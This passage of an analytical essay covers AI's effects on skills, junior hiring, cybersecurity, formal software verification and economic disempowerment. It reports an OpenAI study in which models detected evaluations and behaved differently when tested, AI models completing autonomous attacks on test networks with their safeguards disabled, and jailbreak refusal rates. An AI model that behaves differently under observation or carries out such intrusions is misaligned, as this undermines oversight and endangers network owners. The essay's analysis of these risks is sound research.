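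Programmers show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, but they were not significantly faster. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap was largest in debugging, the skill a person most needs to check AI-written code.

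Quiz scores varied widely with how programmers used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent in the three patterns where programmers relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and from 65 to 86 per cent in the three where they asked about concepts or made sure they understood the code. The programmers chose their own approach, so those who were already better learners may have been more likely to use the assistant in these last three ways.

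*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is a longer and far larger study, covering 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who had reached elite contests. Some people may practise with AI while others use it to avoid practising, but the association doesn't establish the cause.

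*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) measured memory in another experiment, with 55 students. Those with AI finished in 16 minutes and those without it in 24, but only 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 85 per cent of the other group. Forgetting code you did not write is less serious than being unable to write it.

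AI can also improve unaided skill. Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had been able to use an AI assistant while learning did better, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI evaluated and guided their attempts, and they improved markedly. The results so far establish that AI can reduce learning when it does the work the learner was supposed to practise. But most of these studies are short, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the results do not establish lasting loss of skill.

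### Fewer beginners

People become experts partly by doing simple work under someone more experienced. If AI does that work more cheaply, each firm saves money by hiring fewer beginners, but the whole industry later has fewer experts.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations between late 2022 and mid-2025. Employment among older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied job advertisements and CVs from about 285,000 American firms and found that those that adopted generative AI went on to employ fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

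AI may not be the main cause of the fall in junior programming jobs. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and an American tax change that year made software development more expensive. Advertisements for programming jobs began to fall before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a fall after controlling for anything that affected a whole firm. But a firm that needs to save money may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study's method would not fully rule this out. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire. AI probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

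Any shortage of experts would appear years after the drop in hiring that caused it. Suppose that an industry hires 1,000 beginners a year, who need ten years to become experts and then work for another 30. It has 30,000 experts. If hiring halves, the number of experts stays the same for ten years. Even if the industry then notices the problem and immediately returns to hiring 1,000 a year, the number falls to 25,000 over the next ten years, because 1,000 experts retire each year and only 500 trainees replace them. Employers could speed up recovery by training more people than usual, if enough experts have time to teach them.

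### Skills that people can afford to lose

Many skills have disappeared without harm. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken people's memories. It probably did, but readers gained far more than they lost. Engineers no longer use slide rules, and few drivers could navigate by the stars. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* treats the long record of such warnings as a reason to doubt the latest one, about AI.

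A skill is safe to lose when the tool that replaces it is reliable and people do not need the skill to notice when the tool fails. Calculators meet both conditions for most purposes, but autopilots do not, because pilots may have to take over in an emergency. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft. AI is more like an autopilot as long as people have to catch its mistakes, though their skill matters less if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

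Models may also come to depend less on human writing. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The proof exists in a form that software can check. A model can therefore learn from its own attempts at such problems without anyone writing down the answer, and its discoveries become general knowledge.

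This is the best answer to the baseline version of the knowledge-collapse model, in which all new general knowledge comes from people. It also applies to programming, because a model can read a new library's documentation and run the code. It applies much less to medicine or local politics, where someone has to examine patients or attend meetings before there is anything for a model to learn from.

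### Telling erosion from harmless substitution

Most experiments test people minutes or days after they used AI. A better test of erosion would follow them for a year or more, measuring what they can do without AI and how quickly practice restores any lost skill. Doctors whose skills are back to normal after a week have lost little, but someone who never learnt to debug may need years to learn. Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to later tests without AI, while varying whether the AI gives them answers or hints. No study she reviewed had done this for general-purpose chatbots on a large scale.

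How well doctors perform with AI also matters, not just their unaided skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers. If results like this hold up over the years, patients gain even if radiologists become worse on their own. The critical cases are those in which the AI is wrong. Sánchez also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave incorrect suggestions or missed a cancer. Hospitals could track how often doctors catch such errors. If doctors catch fewer each year and the AI's errors do not become correspondingly rarer, the loss of skill is doing harm.

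For shared knowledge, researchers could test the newest models on software that has been widely discussed in public and on equally complex software released after the discussion dried up. If the models do equally well on both, they didn't need the missing discussion. If they do worse on the newer software, even when they can read its documentation and run it, they still need the help that people used to give one another on Stack Overflow.

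## AI, computer security and safety testing

AI also depends on secure computer networks, and damage to them shows sooner than a loss of human skill. An AI agent that answers someone's email or pays their bills needs access to their accounts, and few people will grant it on a network they don't trust. But a model that can write good software can also find flaws in the software people already use. Better models could therefore make agents more useful while making networks less safe, which would be a progress trap in the strict sense.

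Security has an advantage over antibiotics because a software flaw usually stays fixed once someone has repaired it, whereas bacteria evolve resistance to each new drug. The model that found the flaw can often help with the repair, too. Much therefore depends on how fast people can make and install repairs, which is a form of absorption that can be partly measured.

### From a flaw to an installed repair

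Someone first has to find the flaw. The program's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then confirm that it is real and write a repair, known as a patch. Finally, everyone who runs the program has to install the new version, and until they do, attackers can still use the flaw.

AI has sped up the search for bugs most. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models the source code of programs with 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one. Opus 4.5, released two months later, found five, and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15. The newer models had memorized many of the older bugs during training, which inflates their scores. Of the nine bugs that no model had memorized, the three models found none, one and five respectively, so memorization doesn't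 explain all of the improvement.

Writing a repair takes longer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports an average of two weeks for a serious flaw. Maintainers also have to filter out many poor AI-generated bug reports, and by May 2026 some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

To install an update, staff have to know which systems they run, test that the update doesn't break anything, and find a time to switch machines off. Some old industrial equipment is hard to update at all, as a security executive explains in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. AI can help with the testing, but a hospital still has to decide when it can shut down a scanner. To allow for this delay, the software industry usually follows a convention of withholding the details of a flaw for about 45 days after a patch is available.

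A flaw in widely used software can force many organisations to make urgent updates at once. In late October 2026, governments and companies worked on urgent updates after people using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites rely on, according to Boston 25 News (*UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*).

### A queue of repairs

Suppose a large collection of software contains 2,000 unknown flaws. With AI, people find a tenth of the remaining ones each month, while maintainers can repair 60 a month. After t months, the number of known flaws awaiting repair is

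2,000 × (1 − 0.9^t) − 60t,

until the queue is empty.

**Illustration with invented numbers**

| Month | Flaws found so far | Waiting, at 60 repairs a month | Waiting, at 120 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 140 | 80 |
| 5 | 819 | 519 | 219 |
| 12 | 1,435 | 715 | 0 |
| 24 | 1,840 | 400 | 0 |
| 33 | 1,938 | 0 | 0 |

At 60 repairs a month, the queue peaks after a year and takes almost three years to clear. Doubling the repair rate lowers the peak by more than two-thirds and clears the queue within a year. Either way, the software ends up with far fewer flaws than it started with. But this assumes nobody adds new ones. If new code brings 80 more flaws a month, maintainers who can repair only 60 will never catch up, so the outcome depends partly on whether AI writes cleaner code than people do.

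Anthropic publishes figures for a real queue, the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, not all checked | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they checked, so false alarms explain little of the backlog. (Another 3,225 flaws went to maintainers without that check, which is why the number reported is so close to the number confirmed.) The total found grew from 23,019 in May by about 90 a day until November, although the later count also includes flaws that other Claude models found. Even if maintainers had made all 629 repairs in that period, they would have averaged fewer than four a day. Anthropic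 probably misses some unannounced repairs, but it would have to miss a great many to close that gap.

A queue of flaws also overstates the danger, because attackers never use most of them. Tech Trenches' *Why AI Security Tools Still Need Your Engineers* cites the security company VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used only about 1 per cent of the flaws catalogued in 2025. That share could rise as AI makes attacks easier to prepare.

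### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, warned that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using automated tools designed to test a network's defences, and had broken into some organisations and disrupted others. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that many attackers paired these tools with cheap open models.

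The attacks were faster and more persistent than before, but UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that they mostly exploited problems that organisations had let build up over years, rather than new software bugs or known ones awaiting a patch. CyberScoop reported that the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. For most of these victims, the main problem was therefore still routine maintenance they had put off, rather than the long queue of software repairs.

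The change was sharper in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold. Investigators suspect AI was involved in many of the cases, but the count can't show how many would have happened without it.

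On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to automate several stages of their attacks, with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the targets included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China carried out a series of breaches of American government systems, though US agencies have not confirmed this and China denies it.

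None of these sources measures how much of the damage AI caused. The NCSC's last annual review counted 1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, but it covers the year to 31 August, not the autumn. Because the three countries agree, a real increase is likely, and the next annual figures should show its size more clearly.

### The hardest test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI can take control of them unaided. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an entire attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports results on a much better protected network, whose designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs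 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

The institute turned off the models' safeguards for the test, and no person or AI was defending the network. One standard protection was switched off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The result shows that the models can do difficult security research on their own, but not that they could defeat an alert security team.

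Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expressed the same reservations. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the poor practices the centre often finds.

Safeguards make this harder for anyone using the public versions. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. But a developer can't monitor a model that people download and run on their own machines. AISI's work suggests that such models are four to six months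 behind the best, so Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. He advises organisations to install patches within hours.

### What defenders have gained

An AI developer can let defenders use a new model before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including companies whose software much of the internet runs on. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Firefox's millions of users get those fixes when they update, without needing access to the model.

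Companies have also repaired their own software much faster than volunteers can. In the first three weeks that a tool for suggesting fixes was available, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed to the businesses' control of their own code, which meant they didn't have to go through an outside maintainer. This suggests that much of the delay in open-source repairs comes from a shortage of people with the time and authority to accept them. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits tried to ease that shortage by having engineers check each finding before it reached a maintainer. They submitted 64 proposed changes to 19 open-source projects in the first week.

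Governments are doing similar work. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a British pilot project in which AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code, and a five-year programme to build automated defences nationwide. AISI has also used models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*).

### Proving that software is safe

Repairing flaws one at a time can't show that none are left, and neither can ordinary testing, because there are too many cases to try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 585 years to check them all. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program follows a stated rule, such as never writing outside its own memory, for every input the proof covers.

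Such proofs used to take far too long to write for most software. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months. AI suits this work because a small program can check each proof. Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

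Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes applying formal verification to 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In a project with the company Theorem, Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into precise mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points (places where other code can call the library) would not crash under specified conditions. Separate software checked the proofs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary tests had missed for years. One appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

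The proofs cover only certain properties of fairly simple programs, running on one type of processor in a modelled version of Linux. A proof is also only as good as the rule it proves. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must first write down how the program should behave, and designers can't foresee everything that users will do. In Anthropic's test with 21 known bugs, a method based on informal proofs found eight when Claude Mythos 5 had to work out the rules itself, and all 21 when researchers supplied them.

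If AI writes both the rules for software and the proofs that the software follows them, developers may trust software that correctly follows the wrong rule. Two founders of the verification company Proofcraft have warned about this false sense of security. Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis sells software testing, says the company spent millions of dollars on verification and its own tests still found problems.

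### Who gains in the long run

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that making proofs of software correctness easy to produce could end the race to patch the next flaw. Galois sells verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but there are good reasons to expect that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. Defenders can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and one repair or proof protects every copy. Tech Trenches replies that attackers can run the same models on the same code, so better discovery gives neither side an advantage. That is true of open-source software once both sides have the model, but less true of a company's private code or during the months when only defenders have access to the model.

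The stronger objection concerns systems that nobody updates. Suppose a company has 100 systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw that an attacker can find and use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 63 per cent. Suppose better software then cuts each system's chance to 0.1 per cent for 90 of them, while AI raises it to 10 per cent for the ten old ones that nobody updates. The chance of at least one flaw rises slightly, to 68 per cent, even though nine-tenths of the systems are ten times safer. If the company could replace the ten old systems with new ones, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

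Old computer systems are another case of lock-in, because they may control a factory or a water supply and cost a great deal to replace. According to techUK, the NCSC is concerned that the gap is widening between organisations with AI-assisted defences and poorly protected ones. Well-maintained software will probably become safer than it was before AI, perhaps within a few years. In the meantime, the cost of attacks is falling faster than many organisations can adjust, and a small firm with old equipment may face years of higher risk. Since people can repair or replace most insecure systems, this looks more like a costly transition than a permanent trap.

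### When models suspect a test

Developers also rely on tests to judge whether a model will behave safely, but these tests are less reliable when models can recognise them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models expressed suspicion that they were being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, but only 5 to 24 per cent of comparable cases in real use. The models followed safety warnings less often in the tests, apparently because they sometimes misjudged what the researchers were measuring. A test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. OpenAI says models get better at spotting tests with each generation, so researchers have to keep making tests more realistic and compare the results with how models behave in real use.

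## AI and the economic need for people

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove much of this need and leave most people with little influence over their own societies, even if no AI system ever rebels. They reason in six steps:

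1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because nothing works without their labour and judgement. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. If AI does the work, people lose much of both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little against a company that can run without its staff.
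4. Where harming people already pays, AI will help organisations do it more effectively.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend more on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.
6. Eventually people may control too few resources to meet even their basic needs.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because organisations that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't, much as cautious AI developers fear losing to faster ones. At first, people might be richer than ever while their share of decisions and resources shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable.

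This would be a progress trap in the strict sense for most people, though perhaps not for the owners of AI. AI would undermine people's leverage, their ability to withhold something that those in power need. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from workers. A policy that cuts their incomes by a tenth costs it 8 per cent of its revenue. If workers supplied only 20 per cent and AI companies the rest, the same policy would cost it 2 per cent. The loss of leverage would also be hard to reverse, because people would have to win back their influence with less of it than before, perhaps against an automated police force.

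### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on taxpayers. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can ignore much of the population and buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

The evidence is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic than others. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. That would fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives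 the money.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Position* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which give their citizens free health care and many public jobs. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have few political rights. Citizens live well, although the economy needs their labour much less. Workers can therefore be essential as a group and still have little leverage if each is easy to replace, and rulers sometimes look after people whose labour they don't need. But Gulf citizens cannot vote their rulers out if these benefits stop, so their position resembles relative disempowerment.

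Norway was already a democracy with a working tax system when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This is a good reason to expect established institutions to survive a change in where a government's money comes from, but it is not conclusive. Norway still needed its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and AI could replace them in those roles too.

### The AI layoff trap

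Companies need people as customers as well as staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model what happens when a company replaces a worker with AI and the worker then has less to spend. In their model, the company keeps all of the savings, but most of the lost sales fall on other companies.

One of their examples has seven identical firms. Suppose each has 100 workers who earn $100,000 a year, and AI can do a worker's job for $30,000, saving the firm $70,000. A replaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $70,000. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each replacement therefore cuts the firms' total sales by 0.5 × $70,000 = $35,000, or $5,000 per firm. Fitting AI into the easiest job costs almost nothing, but each further job costs $1,000 more than the last.

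A firm acting alone replaces 65 workers, stopping when the next one would cost $65,000 to replace, which is the $70,000 it saves minus the $5,000 it loses in sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35,000 in sales lost across all of them, and each would stop at 35 workers. In general, if s is the saving per job, ℓ is the spending lost per job, N is the number of firms, and k is how steeply the cost of fitting in AI rises, a firm acting alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. The share that gives the firms the highest joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. The problem is worst in industries with many competitors because each firm bears only a small part of the loss it causes, whereas a monopolist bears all of it.

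**Change in one firm's yearly profit, compared with no automation**

| | Other six each replace 35 | Other six each replace 65 |
|---|---|---|
| This firm replaces 35 | +$612,500 | −$287,500 |
| This firm replaces 65 | +$1,062,500 | +$162,500 |

A firm earns $450,000 more by replacing 65 workers, whatever the other firms do. All seven therefore replace them, and each gains $162,500 when it could have gained $612,500. The workers lose too, since the income of each firm's original staff falls to $5.45 million instead of $7.55 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so the firms can't escape it just by understanding it.

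The next table applies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formulas for several remedies to the same seven firms.

| Remedy | Jobs the firms replace | Best for their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income, or a tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Four firms agree to act together | 50% (the other three: 65%) | 35% |
| Retraining doubles the pay that workers recover | 67% | 50% |
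| Tax of $30,000 per replaced job | 35% | 35% |

A basic income gives everyone the same payment, and a profits tax takes the same fraction of profits, however much firms automate, so neither changes which choice is most profitable. The basic income would still protect living standards. An agreement among all seven firms would work if they kept to it, but each would gain by secretly breaking it. Retraining narrows the gap because replaced workers have more to spend, although firms then replace slightly more of them.

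Only the automation tax closes the gap, by charging each firm for the $30,000 in sales that its rivals lose each time it replaces a worker. If the government spent the revenue on retraining and workers then recovered 60 per cent of their pay, the tax could fall to about $17,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad.

The result that firms automate too much depends on replaced workers recovering less than their old pay. Firms would automate by the right amount if workers recovered all of it, and too little if they found better-paid work. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Letting them spend some reduces the excess automation but doesn't eliminate it.

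The basic model also assumes, less obviously, that each firm sells the same quantity however much it automates, so weaker spending only lowers the price. Customers then get the same goods for less money, but comparing profits and wages in dollars leaves out this gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that everyone loses is therefore less certain when losses are measured by what people can buy. They acknowledge a similar omission when they discuss more productive AI.

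The model also has no central bank that could encourage spending by cutting interest rates. In December 2026 US inflation was too high, so economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have found a weakness in the economy and are not diagnosing a current crisis. They write that the sign to look for is mass layoffs combined with falling profits. But American companies' domestic profits rose by 23.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

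### Jobs and pay in 2026

American employment figures do not suggest that AI is replacing people on a large scale. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but had added an average of 70,000 a month so far that year, up from 9,700 a month in 2025. AI has also created work. According to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), factories and construction firms added almost 200,000 jobs between January and October, partly because of a boom in building data centres. Some of those jobs will last only as long as the boom. But young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have done worse than these totals suggest.

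Pay is weaker than employment. Average hourly wages rose by 3 per cent in the year to November, less than prices. Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics suspects that AI is partly responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*. She points to the difference in pay growth between goods and service industries, but it is hard to conclude more than that from one month's figures. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that a broader measure of hourly pay rose by 1 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, so whether real pay is rising or falling depends on the measure and the months.

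Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, has fallen. In American business outside farming, it fell from over 64 per cent in 2001 to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure for the previous quarter, apparently before a revision.) Across the whole economy, workers received 49.6 per cent of income, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which they get less than half. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share has stayed remarkably stable for over a century.

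AI cannot have caused most of this decline. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that the share began to fall in the 1970s and fell faster in the 2000s. Economists blame cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute says in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) that workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages; if she is right, they were losing that leverage long before chatbots arrived.

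AI can also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. In Taiwan the share fell from 43.03 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 41.27 per cent in 2025. A government statistician quoted in 聯合新聞網's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高* (2026) attributes this to demand for AI hardware, which expanded industries that spend heavily on equipment and relatively little on labour. Not all of the share that workers lose becomes profit. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), the economist Ray Perryman notes that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of American income covers wear on equipment, and that computers and software wear out quickly. But even after allowing for this and for taxes, the share going to profits, interest and rents rose from about 17 per cent in 2000 to 22.6 per cent.

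Workers can still earn more from a smaller share of income if total income grows fast enough. American productivity has risen by 66 per cent since the end of 2000, and hourly pay by 25 per cent after inflation, although part of the gap comes from using different measures of inflation. So most workers have gained from progress, but much less than they would have if their share had stayed constant.

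### Engels' pause

Pay also lagged behind output in early industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years wages rose by 123 per cent, faster than output. He argued that wages lagged at first because the new industries needed a lot of capital, which kept profits high until enough of it had built up.

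Historians disagree about how long and how severe the pause was. Charles Feinstein's wage estimates, published in 1998, are close to Allen's. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier found that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and Gregory Clark's figures are also more optimistic. The answer depends on what workers paid for food, clothing and rent, and on how many days a year they worked. The cause is also uncertain, because England's population doubled and Britain fought long wars against France.

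Irwin and colleagues use the pause to warn that living standards may plummet for 40 years even if new jobs eventually appear. Allen's figures show average wages growing slowly rather than collapsing, though handloom weavers and some other groups lost heavily. The recovery may be less reassuring than it looks, because British industry still needed large numbers of workers, whose unions and, from 1867, votes helped them claim more of what they produced. AI could weaken that need for labour. But workers in today's democracies already have the vote, which most British workers lacked during the pause.

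### New work and political resistance

Many economists expect new tasks to replace the old ones, as they have before. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Cheaper products can also increase demand. In nineteenth-century America, machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth, but the number of weavers grew because people bought much more cloth. Goldman Sachs analysts expect AI to displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs and create new ones, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026).

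That would be a painful adjustment, but it would leave people with plenty of economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may learn the new tasks too. In their simplified projection, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. Healthy wages today would then be an example of masking. Besides wages, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major company decisions AI systems make.

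People may also resist before they lose the power to do so. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment understate conflict and collective action. They include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but omit feedback that would slow it. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so the belief that it will take their jobs could lead to strikes, new political movements and bans before many jobs are lost. Such a conflict could itself be very disruptive, so Jedlička does not conclude that everything will turn out well.

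This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, but they mostly answer by describing how companies, states and culture would weaken resistance. Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance would be.

Retired people offer some evidence that votes can protect those whose labour the economy doesn't need. They do little paid work, but American politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions. The comparison has limits, because retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves and who still have economic leverage.

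The American elections of November 2026 also showed that voters can punish a government over living standards. President Trump's Republicans lost both houses of Congress, partly because of the high cost of living. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It considered strong AI laws much more likely after the election, though they would still need the president's signature. Voters therefore still have power, but have so far used little of it to influence AI policy.

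### Taxing AI and sharing its ownership

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that companies already count for billing. At a rate of 10 per cent, $1 of AI use would incur 10 cents of tax. The country where the person uses the AI would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too. Cloud companies would check the counts, but nobody has yet worked out how to tax people who run models on their own machines.

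This tax would do little about the layoff trap because it would exempt AI that businesses buy from other businesses, the kind a firm would use to replace its staff. The exemption is meant to avoid discouraging investment. The tax's main purpose is to replace lost revenue from taxes on wages. Even if it succeeded, Kulveit and colleagues would object that a government funded by AI revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens, who would depend on it for their income. The tax could therefore prevent poverty and still weaken citizens' leverage over the government.

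*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that societies treat AI as a commons, a resource that people own and govern together. It also suggests a wealth tax and a basic income if AI causes mass unemployment. Shared ownership would give people a claim on AI's profits that doesn't depend on their work. The richest tenth of American households now own nearly 90 per cent of household-owned shares, so rising profits benefit everyone else much less.

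Who controls the shared asset also matters. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a public fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters opposed letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder for a government to reduce, but poorer owners might sell them, and all owners would still need courts that would protect their property.

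## When further invention solves the problem

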